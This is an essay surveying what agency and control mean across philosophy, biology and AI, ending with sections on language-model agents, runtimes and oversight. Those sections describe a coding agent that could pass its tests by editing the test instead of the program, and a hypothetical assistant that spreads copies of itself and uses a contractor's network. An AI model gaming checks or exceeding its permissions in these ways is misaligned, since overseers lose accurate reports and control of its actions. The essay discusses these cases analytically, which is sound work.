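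Another reply is that holism can come in degrees. For his dimension of intentionality, Dung uses Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak's account of belief. It requires informational states that combine with one another and with different motives, have some internal structure, and adjust to new evidence. An animal could meet these requirements to varying degrees without having Davidson's full network. This seems right for the dog, which may have enough connected expectations about cats and climbing for "it thinks the cat is up there" to be roughly true. Davidson's argument rules out strict laws, but a translation can be useful without being as exact as a strict law.

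### Agency as something people grant

Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, Timaite and Castelle argue that agency is a status people give one another in social interaction, and that it depends on accountability. They reject the search for a property that the disciplines could all be describing. They cite an experiment in which only some of the people who talked with ChatGPT came to see it as an agent. They also warn that companies benefit from calling their products agents, because doing so can shift blame from them to the product.

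They assess definitions on two scales. Flexibility covers controlling one's behaviour, designing it for an end, and anticipating how others will react. Accountability covers being open to praise and blame, having the right to act, and having a duty to act. All six of the 1990s definitions they examine include the first two kinds of flexibility. Only one, by the multi-agent researcher Cristiano Castelfranchi, includes any form of accountability.

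"Action" in the philosopher's sense often implies accountability, while the engineer's sense does not. But accountability doesn't replace questions about what a system can do. Nobody holds a bacterium to account, but there is still a fact about whether it adjusts its tumbling to food. Timaite and Castelle's own scale of flexibility also consists of capacities that a system can have or lack regardless of what people think of it. Dung sets aside everyday attributions of mind to AI because research has found that superficial features such as appearance strongly affect them. If a friendly face can mislead people about a robot, there must be some fact about the robot that they get wrong. A common vocabulary should therefore include accountability as a separate term, with a note of who holds whom to account.

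### Redefining the word or dropping it

Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings warned in 1995 that "agent" could become a "noise term". Bent thinks this has happened in AI. Two papers at the same conference used the word in their titles, one for language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions and the other for programs that learned to play hide and seek. Bent would keep the word for systems that have a lasting, measurable effect on their environment, pursue goals through multi-step planning, and maintain some representation of the environment between interactions. Simple chatbots and image classifiers don't meet this definition.

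Requirements like these would help anyone comparing test results, but applying them takes a lot of judgment because of how they are worded. Bent counts the vacuum cleaner as an agent partly because navigating and recharging are multi-step strategies. But a machine that returns to its dock whenever its battery is low may only be reacting, and the requirements are supposed to exclude purely reactive systems.

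In *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, Gardner and Baulin (2025) propose moving AI research away from the idea of agents altogether. They call a system "agentic" if it only gives an impression of agency, and "agential" if it produces and maintains itself, as only organisms arguably do at present. In their view, a language model transforms large arrays of numbers, and words like "beliefs" and "planning" add no mathematical detail to that description.

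Biehl and Virgo's conditions are a counterexample to the general form of that claim, because they give "belief" a mathematical meaning that a machine can fail to satisfy. A list of array operations also wouldn't help the user of the travel assistant guess whether it will rebook her when a train is cancelled. Gardner and Baulin are right that words like "belief" can make researchers think they have explained a mechanism when they have only named it. But labels as similar as "agentic" and "agential" are likely to cause new confusion, and dropping "agent" would leave "goal", "memory" and "action" as ambiguous as before.

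### How to test a translation

A translation should at least preserve predictions, including predictions about changes that nobody has tried. Hallgren's main example is a slime mould, a single-celled organism that can find the shortest route between two food sources in a maze. It first sends tubes down every path, then withdraws from the dead ends. He writes a control theorist's version as

rate of change of ρᵢ = α(ρᵢ* − ρᵢ) + β × the sum of (ρⱼ − ρᵢ) over neighbouring segments *j*.

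Here ρᵢ is the density of living material in segment *i*, ρᵢ* is a setpoint that depends on nutrients, and α and β are the strengths of the feedback and of the flow between segments. In at least one small maze, the model does not converge on the best path, contrary to Hallgren's claim that it predicts rapid convergence. Suppose that three segments connect two food sources, each source also has a one-segment dead end, the setpoint is zero except at the food, and α equals β. The densities settle at one half of the food's density in the dead ends and two sevenths in the middle of the route. The dead ends therefore stay denser than the route, whereas the real organism abandons them. Different setpoints could correct this, but only if someone who already knew the route chose them.

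A more successful translation already exists between psychology and AI. Dung notes that the psychologist's distinction between goal-directed control and habit corresponds to the distinction between learning programs that use a predictive model and those that do not. The translation preserves the most important prediction, that only goal-directed control, or a program with a predictive model, responds at once when a food reward loses its value.

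Researchers could test other translations in the same way. One group would rewrite a claim in the common vocabulary. A second group, shown only the new version, would predict what happens after some untried change, such as a new dead end in the maze. If they predicted as well as people who had read the original, the translation would have preserved what the claim implies about behaviour. A third group could translate the new version back, to check that "habit" and "goal-directed action" were still distinct. For the self-sacrificing bacteria, the predictions would have to cover many generations, because the benefit to the neighbours makes a difference over that timescale.

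No such test would distinguish between the two interpretations of the awning, since both predict the same movements in any weather. To decide between them, someone would have to find out what the café's owner wanted the awning for.

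## What makes a controller's control its own?

A café owner decides whether an awning is for rain or for sun, so it seems natural to say that the awning's controller exercises the owner's control and not its own. Hardly anyone would say this about a wild rat. Researchers disagree about where the difference lies. A system's control could be its own if:

- it chose its goal and can replace it (goal-setting);
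- its existence depends on how well it controls (self-maintenance);
- the structure that guides its behaviour lies inside it (internal guidance);
- its physical organisation sorts inputs and outputs into kinds, whoever describes it (own categories);
- it can change parts of the control arrangement while running (runtime authority);
- nobody else keeps the authority to direct it or call it off (no mandate);
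- what it does depends on its own states, such as its goals and beliefs (causal control);
- it wants to be moved by the motive that moves it (endorsement).

Eslami and Yu did not propose runtime authority as a test of ownership, but readers could easily take it for one.

Five cases help compare these answers. A car's cruise control holds 100 km/h because the driver selected that speed. An *E. coli* bacterium swims toward food. The other three guard the same warehouse. One is a dog whose handler trained it to bark at strangers and can call it off. Another is a woman, Ines, who enjoys the work and doesn't know that a surgeon implanted her desire to do it. The last is a robot that keeps patrolling the route its owner programmed, although the owner has died and nobody has taken over.

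### Setting goals and getting them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define being in control as the ability to "set and get goals". They wanted a definition because people who warn about losing control to AI often don't explain what control is. They define a goal as a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. The goal must be something one can reliably achieve, but not something certain to happen anyway. Aiming to win a fair lottery therefore doesn't count as control, and neither does wanting the sun to rise.

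In one account, an entity is whatever sets a goal, and a system is whatever the entity uses to achieve it. A householder is an entity, and her thermostat is a system that sets no goals of its own. Something can also be both at once. A delivery company sets its drivers' routes and schedules, which makes the drivers part of its system, but each driver is also an entity who sets smaller goals about how to drive and deliver the parcels. The company can't steer every truck, so it uses rules and bonuses to make the drivers' goals fit its own.

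Whether an entity's control is its own depends only on what sets its goals. To achieve those goals, it also needs a working feedback loop, subsystems with compatible goals, and enough capacity to handle disturbances, all of which affect how much control it has. For example, a heater that is too weak for a blizzard lacks the capacity to keep a room at its set temperature.

An entity must also be able to change goals that fail or stop being worthwhile. A person who can't find a job may send more applications, or give up the search and retire early. Chin and colleagues arrange goals in a hierarchy, with day-to-day operational goals at the bottom and ideals at the top, and hold that someone can have control at one level and lack it at another. In the warehouse, the dog decides which side of the fence to run along and the robot chooses its way around a fallen pallet, but the handler decided that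 the dog should guard, and the robot did not choose to patrol.

The criterion is harder to apply at the top of the hierarchy. Chin and colleagues acknowledge that people's beliefs and values shape their high-level goals, and that people may not have consciously chosen those values. They also allow for goals that nobody ever stated, such as the aim of mathematics as a field to discover truths, which observers can infer from what mathematicians do. An observer could similarly infer a goal from a thermostat's behaviour. The likeliest difference is that mathematicians can renegotiate what their field is for, whereas a thermostat can't change its own set point. If so, the ability to replace a goal matters more than having chosen it.

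### Who can call it off

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) treats the origin of a goal as irrelevant. He wants someone to remain answerable for AI assistants that act without waiting for a request. His central notion is the mandate, a record of what an agent may do on behalf of a person, called the principal. The principal creates the mandate by authorising the agent and can revoke it. Ferreira calls an agent delegated if a mandate is in force and autonomous otherwise, which gives "autonomous" yet another sense.

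Ferreira separates three relations that people often run together:

- where the agent's goals came from;
- who owns the agent, and so keeps it running and can shut it down;
- who retains authority over what it pursues.

Whether an agent is autonomous in his sense depends only on whether someone else keeps authority over its goals. If a builder writes all of an agent's goals but keeps no authority over them, the agent is autonomous from its first step. A self-driving car, though usually called autonomous, is delegated because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip.

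Even a thermostat's setpoint is a minimal mandate, since whoever set it gave the device a task and can change or cancel that task. But the thermostat isn't an agent by Ferreira's definition, which requires an agent to have standing intentions, perceive its situation, judge what matters at the moment, select among permitted actions, and revise itself in response to feedback. The thermostat is therefore a "delegated system", while a device with neither agency nor a mandate is an "unmandated system".

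Under these definitions, if the robot meets the conditions for agency, it becomes autonomous the day its owner dies, because nobody is left who can revoke its instructions. This happens even though nothing inside the robot has changed. An heir who can switch it off is its new owner, but the robot becomes delegated again only if someone takes over its instructions, with the authority to change or cancel them.

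This criterion makes sense for tracking who is answerable, but it is a poor guide to whose judgement is being used. An estate agent selling a client's house acts under a mandate, but her opinion of its value is still her own. The criterion also gives an odd result for Ines. Nobody has authority over her guarding if the surgeon has vanished, but he would arguably hold a mandate if he kept a remote control that could cancel the desire, even though Ines would notice no difference unless he used it.

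### Control variables and free will

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, sets three conditions for free will, which he applies alike to people, animals and machines:

- **Intentional agency.** The system acts toward goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities.** It has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control.** Its intentional states are the causes that make the difference to what it does.

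Anything that meets all three conditions has free will, whether or not it is conscious. List does not require it to have controlled everything that shaped its character. A judge deciding whether someone signed a contract freely doesn't require this either, and by that standard nobody would be responsible for anything.

Computers seem to fail the second condition, because a deterministic program can do only one thing next. List replies, much as MacKay did about a switch, that more than one thing is possible once we leave out detail. Suppose the description "intruder at the north gate, battery half full" fits a million exact states of the robot's memory. In 600,000 of them the robot goes left around the building, and in the rest it goes right. The description therefore allows both turns, although each exact state allows only one. List thinks free will concerns possibilities at the level where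 we describe agents, and that these are real even if the underlying machinery is deterministic. The argument is sound but limited, because a tossed coin also has two possible outcomes in this sense. The second condition therefore relies on the first to establish that something is there to choose.

List uses two tests for causal control. Your intention to vote "yes" is the difference-making cause of your raised arm if you wouldn't have raised it without that intention, and if you would have raised it with the same intention in similar circumstances. The exact state of your neurons does worse on the first test, because if a few of them had fired slightly differently, you would probably still have meant to vote "yes" and raised your arm. List calls the intention a control variable, a quantity whose changes lead to systematic changes in something else.

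A cruise control's stored speed passes both tests. If it had been 90, the car would not be doing 100, and when it is 100, the car also holds that speed on a slightly different hill. So causal control by itself doesn't exclude simple devices. List excludes thermostats and chess computers because we can explain them at least as well without mentioning choice. We can't do this for people, and he thinks the same may be true of sufficiently complex AI. Unlike Dennett in some of his writings, List treats the success of choice-based explanations only as evidence of agency, not as what makes something an agent.

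Sven Nyholm argued in 2018 that robots such as self-driving cars act in collaborations that humans start, supervise and manage, rather than on their own. Christian List answers that a system that waits for instructions can still make choices once it has them, much as a hibernating animal is an agent again when it wakes.

A harder problem is that an outcome can have several control variables along the same causal chain. Suppose the surgeon has a dial that strengthens or weakens Ines's desire to guard the warehouse. Whether she turns up tonight then depends on both her desire and the dial. As long as the desire isn't a compulsion, which would rule out free will, Ines appears to meet List's conditions even while the surgeon controls the dial. Control variables show where someone could intervene to change what she does, but not whether the control is hers or the surgeon's.

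### Endorsement and manipulation

Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked for the answer in people's attitudes to their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, and a second-order desire is a desire to have a certain desire. His example of a second-order desire is a doctor who wants to crave a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who doesn't want to take the drug. Frankfurt was more interested in second-order volitions, his term for wanting a particular desire to be the one that moves you to act.

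Frankfurt compared two addicts with the same physical condition, both of whom always give in to their craving. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to abstain, and he wants the desire to abstain to win. By siding with that desire, he makes it "more truly his own", so he can truthfully say that the craving moves him against his will. The other addict may have the same two desires, but he doesn't care which of them wins. Frankfurt called him a wanton, and put very young children and all non-human animals with desires in the same class. A wanton may reason well about how to get what it wants without ever considering whether to want it.

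Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* describes a third addict, who is glad of his craving and would do whatever it took to get it back if it faded. He can't resist the drug, but he endorses the desire that moves him. On this account, Ines's desire is also her own, because she is happy to have it. The question of whether a desire is its own doesn't arise for the dog, because the dog is a wanton.

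But the surgeon could have implanted Ines's approval along with her desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) treats endorsement produced by brainwashing as a central objection to theories like Frankfurt's, and adds that someone could manipulate a person's brain to make their endorsements highly responsive to reasons. Ines would then have the same pattern of attitudes as a colleague who came to love night work over twenty years. If the colleague's motive is her own and Ines's isn't, endorsement alone doesn't make a motive a person's own.

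The entry describes several ways to respond:

- Strict defenders of endorsement accept that it doesn't matter where an attitude came from. Ines governs herself as much as her colleague does.
- Others, including John Christman and Alfred Mele, require the endorsement to come from the person's own reasoning. They then have to distinguish her own reasoning from indoctrination without assuming an answer to the original question.
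- Some philosophers look instead at whether a motive responds to good reasons. Ines's desire is more her own if she would leave when the warehouse caught fire. But the surgeon could have arranged for that too.
- Incompatibilists hold that nobody governs herself if events beyond her control determine her motives. Manipulation only makes this easier to see.

Frankfurt also faced a regress. If a desire is mine because I endorse it, someone can ask whether the endorsement is mine, and so on. He replied in 1971 that a person can commit herself so decisively that no further question remains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, he later appealed to satisfaction with one's motives, an absence of "restlessness or resistance". But a surgeon who altered someone's motives could also remove any restlessness about them, so its absence may not show that the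 motives are her own.

Suppose someone now tells Ines about the operation. She might be horrified and quit, or she might think it over, find that she could give up the job, and decide to keep it. In the second case it is hard to insist that the desire is still the surgeon's. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* supports this reading, holding that a person needn't be the ultimate source of her desires as long as she can assess them critically. The surgeon could have damaged her ability to assess them, but that damage would be part of her present condition and would matter just as much if an illness had caused it.

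### Eight criteria, five cases

The entries below apply each criterion to the five cases, most of which its authors did not discuss.

| Criterion | Cruise control | Bacterium | Guard dog | Ines | Ownerless robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-setting | No: the driver picks the speed | No: it can't pick or drop a goal | Partly: it chooses how to guard, not whether | Partly: she didn't pick the goal but may be able to drop it | Partly: it picks its path, not its task |
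| Self-maintenance | No: a wrong speed does it no harm | Yes: it starves if it fails for long | Partly: it keeps itself alive, but not by guarding | Partly: as for the dog | No: it recharges but can't rebuild its parts |
| Internal guidance | A little: a stored speed directs the throttle | Little: the gradient outside guides it | Yes: its brain directs its muscles | Yes: the desire is in her brain, whoever put it there | Yes: a stored route directs its wheels |
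| Own categories | Yes, if digital: it sorts speeds into steps | Probably: its receptors sort molecules and its motors turn two ways | Yes: it tells strangers from staff | Yes | Yes: its software sorts what it detects |
| Runtime authority | No: only the driver changes the setting | Arguably: it resets its own receptors | Yes: it learns | Yes: she can revise even her plans | Some: it replans its path |
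| No mandate | No: the driver can cancel | Yes, but it is probably too simple to be an agent | No: the handler can call it off | Yes, unless the surgeon can cancel the desire | Yes, until someone takes over its instructions |
| Causal control | The stored speed passes, but it isn't an intention | Receptor activity passes, but chemistry explains it | Probably: what it wants affects what it does | Yes, unless the desire is a compulsion | Unclear: its code may explain it just as well |
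| Endorsement | No: it has no desires | No: as far as anyone knows | No: Frankfurt classes it as a wanton | Yes, but the surgeon could have implanted that too | No: it doesn't evaluate its task |

The dog ranks above the robot on some rows and below it on others. The dog learns, gets hungry and probably acts on what it wants, but it fails the mandate test because its handler can command it. The robot passes that test because its handler has died. Counting the "yes" entries wouldn't produce a better ranking, because being free of a handler and having something to lose are different properties that can't be added together.

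### The argument from design

Many people would deny the robot goals of its own for a reason that has nothing to do with whether its owner is alive, which is that somebody designed it. Soto and Sonnenschein's view that a machine's apparent agency comes from its creators is close to this. The argument has two premises:

1. A designer chose the goals of every designed system.
2. A goal that someone else chose for a system is not the system's own.

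The first premise is doubtful for machines that learn, because their designers choose a training process and may not foresee what the machines end up pursuing. But the second premise is more important, since the patrol robot's owner did choose its task.

People, like controllers, have goals they didn't choose. This is a problem for one argument for the second premise, that a goal can be yours only if you chose it. Nobody chose to feel hunger or to want company. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that social and biological forces affect human goals and possibly determine them completely. It cites an experiment in which people were more likely to side with the opposing party on a contentious issue after being misled into thinking that members of their own party had done so. Nor could a person choose all of her goals, because to choose the first she would need some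 basis for preferring it, and she couldn't have chosen that basis too.

A defender could narrow the premise from goals the system didn't choose to goals another agent chose for it, which would exempt evolved goals because evolution isn't an agent. To test this, imagine that Ines has a twin who acquired the same desire from a small stroke. The twin behaves as Ines does, is equally pleased, and is equally able to quit. If a goal is alien only when another agent chose it, the desire is the twin's own but not Ines's. Yet most people would probably find both cases disturbing for the same reason, which is that the desire didn't arise from anything either woman thought or cared about.

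Guard dogs are also a problem for the narrowed premise. Breeders selected some of them for wariness of strangers over many generations, whereas natural selection made wolves wary. It is hard to believe that a wolf's wariness is its own but a guard dog's belongs to its ancestors' breeders.

Evolution differs from design in ways that matter, but these differences don't always separate designed systems from evolved ones. An engineer may be able to change a robot's goal after building it, while natural selection can't change a living animal's goals. This difference in retained authority disappears if the engineer loses access to the robot. Designers also usually give machines goals that serve the designer, while many evolved drives, such as hunger, help keep the animal alive. Yet selection favours whatever leaves descendants, which is why male *Antechinus* mate themselves to death, and an engineer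 could build a robot whose only task was to preserve itself. We can also ask a designer to justify a goal, while there is nobody to ask about hunger. This matters a great deal for blame, but it doesn't change how the goal works in the robot.

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024) describes all agents as authentic, in the sense that their actions derive from what they have experienced and learned as individuals. The patrol robot would be somewhat authentic if it had learned that the north gate is often left open and now went there first. The cruise control would not be, because it learns nothing. Since this criterion depends on an individual's past instead of its origin, it treats designed and evolved systems alike. But someone else can arrange an individual's experience, as the handler did for the dog. The criterion therefore needs to distinguish teaching from manipulation,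 which simple versions of the historical reply about Ines failed to do.

A system's goal can therefore be its own even if a designer gave it that goal. Design often comes with other conditions that count against ownership, such as an operator being able to rewrite the goal or the system being unable to reconsider it, and it is better to check for those directly.

### Facts, and what "own" is for

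More information would settle some of these disagreements. Someone could find out whether anyone still has the password to the robot's instructions. The handler could test whether the dog barks to get its reward by making that reward less attractive, as experimenters did with rats and food pellets. If Ines learned about the operation, her reaction would be evidence of whether she can give up the desire. Researchers could also test whether attributing goals to the robot helps them predict anything that they couldn't predict just as easily from its code.

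Other disagreements would remain even if everyone knew all the facts of the case. Two people could agree on every detail of Ines's operation, her psychology and what she will do next, and still disagree about whether the desire is hers. The incompatibilist's position involves both a question about the world, whether earlier events determine our choices, and a question physics can't answer, whether determined choices would still be our own.

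Even when people agree on the facts, whether a controller's control counts as its own can depend on why they are asking. If the ownerless robot knocks down a boy who has climbed the fence, a court deciding who must pay needs to know who owned the robot and who had authority over it. An engineer trying to prevent another accident needs to know the robot's control variables and what it can change about itself. Someone who wonders whether scrapping the robot would wrong it will care more about whether it has anything to lose, or any attitude to its own motives. Without contradiction, the robot's control can count as its own for deciding who pays but not for deciding whether scrapping it would wrong it.

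An answer that suits one purpose can mislead when used for another. A lawyer for the dead owner's estate might argue that the estate owes nothing because nobody was directing the robot and its actions were therefore its own. Under Ferreira's account, that conclusion doesn't follow even if the actions were the robot's own, because he assigns responsibility to the machine's current owner when no mandate is in force.

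## Language models and AI agents: where the control sits

Unlike a patrol robot, a language agent has no obvious boundary. Part of it is the language model, a neural network that a company trained mostly on text, and the rest is ordinary software, often written by other programmers and run on other computers. The two parts share control, so anyone who asks whether a language agent's control is its own must first find out which part is exercising it.

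### One small task

By itself, a language model turns text into text. *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) writes it as a function *f* that gives each possible output a probability, depending on the prompt. A random draw then picks the output, token by token, where a token is a word or part of a word. The surrounding software, called the runtime, harness or scaffold, puts this function in a loop:

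- outputₜ is a random draw from *f*(promptₜ);
- observationₜ is the result of any tool that outputₜ calls for, turned into text;
- promptₜ₊₁ = promptₜ + outputₜ + observationₜ.

The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted, usually stay the same throughout a task. Whatever the agent learns during it goes into the prompt or files.

Suppose a school's boiler turns off at 5 p.m. on Fridays instead of 4 p.m., and the caretaker asks a coding agent to correct the heating program so that it passes all twelve tests. The runtime builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, descriptions of three tools (read a file, edit a file, run the tests) and the caretaker's request. The model writes that it should find the failing test first, and adds a request to run the tests. The runtime parses this output, picking out the request and checking its format, then runs the tests and adds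 the result to the prompt. Eleven tests passed, and the Friday test failed because the program returned 17:00 instead of 16:00. Over the next three rounds, the model generates requests to read the timetable, change one line and run the tests again. All twelve pass. The model then reports the result without requesting a tool, so the runtime stops. It would also have stopped after 20 rounds.

| Step | What the agent measures | What it sets | Who fixed the reference value |
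|---|---|---|---|
| Build the prompt | Length of the text so far | What the model receives | The developer, who chose a maximum length |
| Produce output | Everything in the prompt | The next token, again and again | Nobody fixed a single value: the request and the model's training both shape the output |
| Parse the output | Its format and the tool it names | Whether the call goes ahead | The developer, who chose the format and the permitted tools |
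| Call the test tool | When the program turns the boiler off | A report of pass or fail | Whoever wrote the test and chose 4 p.m. |
| Return the observation and repeat | Eleven passes out of twelve | The next edit to the program | The caretaker, who asked for all twelve |
| Stop | Whether the output names a tool, and the number of rounds | Whether the loop continues | The developer, who set both rules, though the model's output triggers the first |

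A thermostat's designer builds the comparison between temperature and setpoint into the device. In this agent, the model compares eleven with twelve by processing the test report together with the request, and the runtime contains no code for that comparison.

The agent could also get twelve passes by changing the Friday test so that it expects 5 p.m. The one-line program does the same thing when it sets its setpoint to the latest reading. The developer can prevent this by making the test files read-only. Otherwise, whether the agent changes the test depends on what the model learned in training. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends checking the observed state of the world against the task instead of asking the same model whether it succeeded. Here, somebody could check whether the boiler turns off at 4 p.m.

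Feedback matters more as tasks get longer. If each of fifty steps is right with probability 0.98 and nothing corrects the mistakes, the chance that all fifty are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the agent notices and repairs nine mistakes in ten, that chance rises to about 90%.

### The Cartesian cut

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) calls the boundary between model and runtime the Cartesian cut, after Descartes's division of mind from body, though it makes no claim about minds. The model is a learned core, and the engineered runtime holds the memory, tools, permissions, and rules for retrying and stopping. Information passes between them only as text or other symbols in a format the runtime can parse.

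The paper contrasts this arrangement with the brain, where prediction evolved because it improved control. Circuits in the spinal cord stabilise posture, loops through the basal ganglia help select actions, and the cortex influences these older circuits without replacing them. Engineers build language agents in the opposite order, first training a model to predict text and then adding control.

According to the paper, this works because human text is already a product of control. Manuals, program code and bug reports record what people did to get a result, so a model trained on them starts out knowing a good deal about how to break a task into steps. The division between the model and the rest of the system also lets engineers hand exact work to reliable tools, log every call, and restrict what the agent can do without retraining the model.

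The paper describes several costs:

- Small changes to the wording of prompts, the format of tools or the storage of memory can change the agent's behaviour. A model may also seem less capable than it is until somebody improves its runtime.
- Anything the model needs from the runtime, such as how many rounds remain, has to pass through a narrow channel of symbols.
- The reasoning that the model writes out looks like an explanation of its behaviour, but it may not match the computation that produced the action.
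- A model that has learned from records of other people's actions may be a poor judge of what will happen when it acts through a particular tool.

There is direct evidence for the first of these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* discusses SWE-agent, which gave a language model commands and feedback designed for models instead of people. It solved 12.5% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of software repair tasks, on a single try. That score is long out of date, but it measured the model and the interface together. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) lists five components that a runtime can switch on or off: planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. One model can therefore be the core of 2⁵ = 32 different agents, even with the same prompts.

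In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out that a language model stores intermediate results for each token and draws on them at later ones. This qualifies the claim in *The Cartesian Cut* that all of a language agent's internal states have to become tokens to affect later steps. In Llama 3 70B, the prediction made at token 101 uses 64,000 links to earlier positions, each carrying 128 numbers. In one experiment they describe, Claude, Anthropic's model, had to write a line rhyming with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before the model began the line and steered the line toward that word. The same model can rebuild all these stored results from the transcript, so an unwritten plan can carry over from one token to the next only if the text so far would lead the same model to form it again. The narrow channel of tokens therefore mainly limits what passes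 between the model and the runtime.

### Moving control outward or inward

*The Cartesian Cut* calls control exogenous when people or software outside the model carry it out, and endogenous when the model has learned to do it. It describes three agent designs as regions on a continuous scale.

| Design | Where control sits | Claimed benefits | Claimed costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded services | Mostly with people, institutions and strict software | Help with planning, checking and forecasting, without a system that acts persistently on its own | Bad advice, persuasion and people who stop checking |
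| Cartesian agents | Divided between model and runtime | Quick gains from adding tools; parts that engineers can inspect and replace | Sensitivity to the runtime, the narrow channel, and errors that build up over long tasks |
| Integrated agents | Mostly in the learned system | Better recovery from disturbances and less dependence on hand-written rules | Harder to constrain or audit, so more depends on what the system has learned to pursue |

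If the school used a bounded service, the model would suggest the edit and an engineer would make it. But an engineer who approved forty edits without reading them would be leaving the decisions to the model. An integrated agent would instead learn from its own results when to run a test, try again or give up. The paper's examples of work in this direction include MuZero and Dreamer, which learn to predict the results of their actions, and robots that learn to turn images and instructions directly into movement.

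The benefits of integration are partly predictions. The paper calls them hypothesised, reports no experiments of its own, and notes that integrated systems need a great deal of data and engineering. Its comparison with the brain is suggestive but not conclusive, because brains also divide control among specialised parts. However, those parts are densely connected and adjust to one another, whereas a programmer has to decide in advance what information the runtime will pass to the model.

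The paper also uses "cut" in two senses. It first says that training is a separate matter, because a model trained by trial and error is still behind the cut if a runtime enforces the rules. Later it says that such training weakens the cut, because the model learns for itself which tools to use and when to stop. Both claims can be true if the first refers to the text interface, which training leaves in place, and the second to which decisions are made on each side of it, which training can change. Oversight becomes harder when decisions move into the model, because an engineer can read a limit of 20 rounds in the runtime's code but can't read a learned habit of stopping that way. Training on results can also teach a model to satisfy the check instead of the intention behind it, for example by editing the Friday test.

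Current products still have the interface. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, the harness defines at least the standing instructions, the available actions, the form in which observations reach the model, what stays in the prompt, and when the run ends. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenClaw also act through terminals, websites and other software tools. Within the limits set by the harness, the model typically decides which tool to use next, what to do with it, and whether the work looks finished.

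Some of the runtime's work is moving into the model, however. Kimi K2.5's maker says the model can direct a swarm of up to 100 sub-agents by itself. In Eslami and Yu's terms, this comes close to the authority to rearrange a workflow while it is running. *The Cartesian Cut* predicts that companies will increasingly sell models bundled with their runtimes. Users would then see a single agent, and could not easily tell which of its limits are enforced by code and which are only learned.

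### The model, the run or the character?

If a coding agent deletes the wrong file, "the agent" could mean the model, the model and its runtime, or the helpful assistant that seems to be speaking. Most philosophers who discuss these candidates are looking for a mind, not a controller, but many of their arguments apply to both.

The model is the weakest candidate, because it is an abstract function that doesn't change during a conversation and behaves very differently in different conversations. A particular computer is no better, because one conversation can move between data centres and one chip serves many conversations. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers identifies what we talk to as a virtual entity tied to a conversation's thread of memory, and calls it a "quasi-agent" with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires.

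Beckmann and Butlin take a different view of conversations in which one model takes over from another. The new model can't use the old one's stored results, so it has to compute its own from the transcript. If the switch came halfway through the rhyming line, the new model might aim for "habit" instead of "rabbit". They conclude that such a conversation probably contains two successive minds, if it contains any.

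Researchers have found directions in a model's internal activity, called persona vectors, that correspond to character traits such as flattery or malice and change its behaviour on many subjects at once. Beckmann and Butlin tested whether a character persists through the stored results of the model's earlier computation. They gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation that had led it to describe itself as conscious, then altered the stored results for its own earlier replies without changing the text. When asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a ghost in the machine every time before the change and a language model every time after it. On twelve other questions, its average score on a scale from ordinary assistant (0) to conscious being (9) fell from 5.5 to 2.1.

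This is good evidence that something inside the model sustains the character, although it comes from one model and one conversation. It doesn't show that the character is a separate individual, since a person can also change character. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) adds that the ordinary idea of an AI almost certainly doesn't include regions of a model's internal activity.

For questions about control, the best candidate is usually the model with its runtime over one run, because only that combination takes in the test report and changes the program. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also places an agent's identity at the level of the scaffold. It points out that an instruction to protect privacy isn't active just because it is in storage; it has to be, for instance, in the standing instructions or in a document that the runtime has retrieved. *Questionnaire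 Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns against inferring an agent's behavior from the answers its model gives without a scaffold, though it calls its evidence preliminary.

Even a run can be hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) imagines a householder in 2030 who accepts an offer to speed up the internet connection. To do this, an AI assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheaper agents. Months later, the network is found to have been using a defence contractor's connection, and the cheaper agents no longer exist. The paper argues that the law needs to identify the person behind each action and the collections of AI systems that share stable goals, because a penalty can deter only something whose goals it affects. These collections may not match any single model, copy or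 conversation.

### The case against autonomy

Language models mostly do not qualify as agents under the biological account of agency. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) applies to them the three conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues had set out earlier.

- **Individuality.** A language model doesn't produce or maintain itself. It isn't even clear what the system would be, since the candidates include the text being processed, the operations that transform it, and hardware that is unaffected by what it computes.
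- **Normativity.** Engineers choose the measure of error used in training, and the model doesn't degrade when it fails. It can often find its mistakes when someone asks, but Barandiaran and Almendros say that it never realises them unprompted.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** A prompt sets the model going, and it reacts. Feeding its outputs back to it and adding tools make the system more of a source of its own activity, so it partly meets this condition.

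They compare the model to Leonard, the man in the film *Memento* who can't form new memories and relies on notes and photographs to pursue his aims. They describe a chatbot as an automaton that takes part in conversation, a "library-that-talks". Its outputs are structured like purposeful behaviour because people with purposes wrote the text it learned from.

The remark about mistakes applies less strongly to agents than to chatbots. The coding agent doesn't need a person to point out the failed test, because it requested the report itself. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that noticing an error by the caretaker's standard is different from having a standard of one's own. That is fair on their account, in which having such a standard depends on having something to lose.

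Arbel and colleagues propose giving AI systems something to lose. People would own a legal entity called an A-corp, but AI systems would run it and use its money to buy computing power. An A-corp that spent badly would run out of money and shut down. Arbel and colleagues expect the A-corps that survive to have coherent goals and respond to fines, though nobody has tested this. People would still make the chips and supply the power, so an A-corp would be more like an ordinary business than like a cell, which builds its own membrane.

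### Beliefs and desires in a text file

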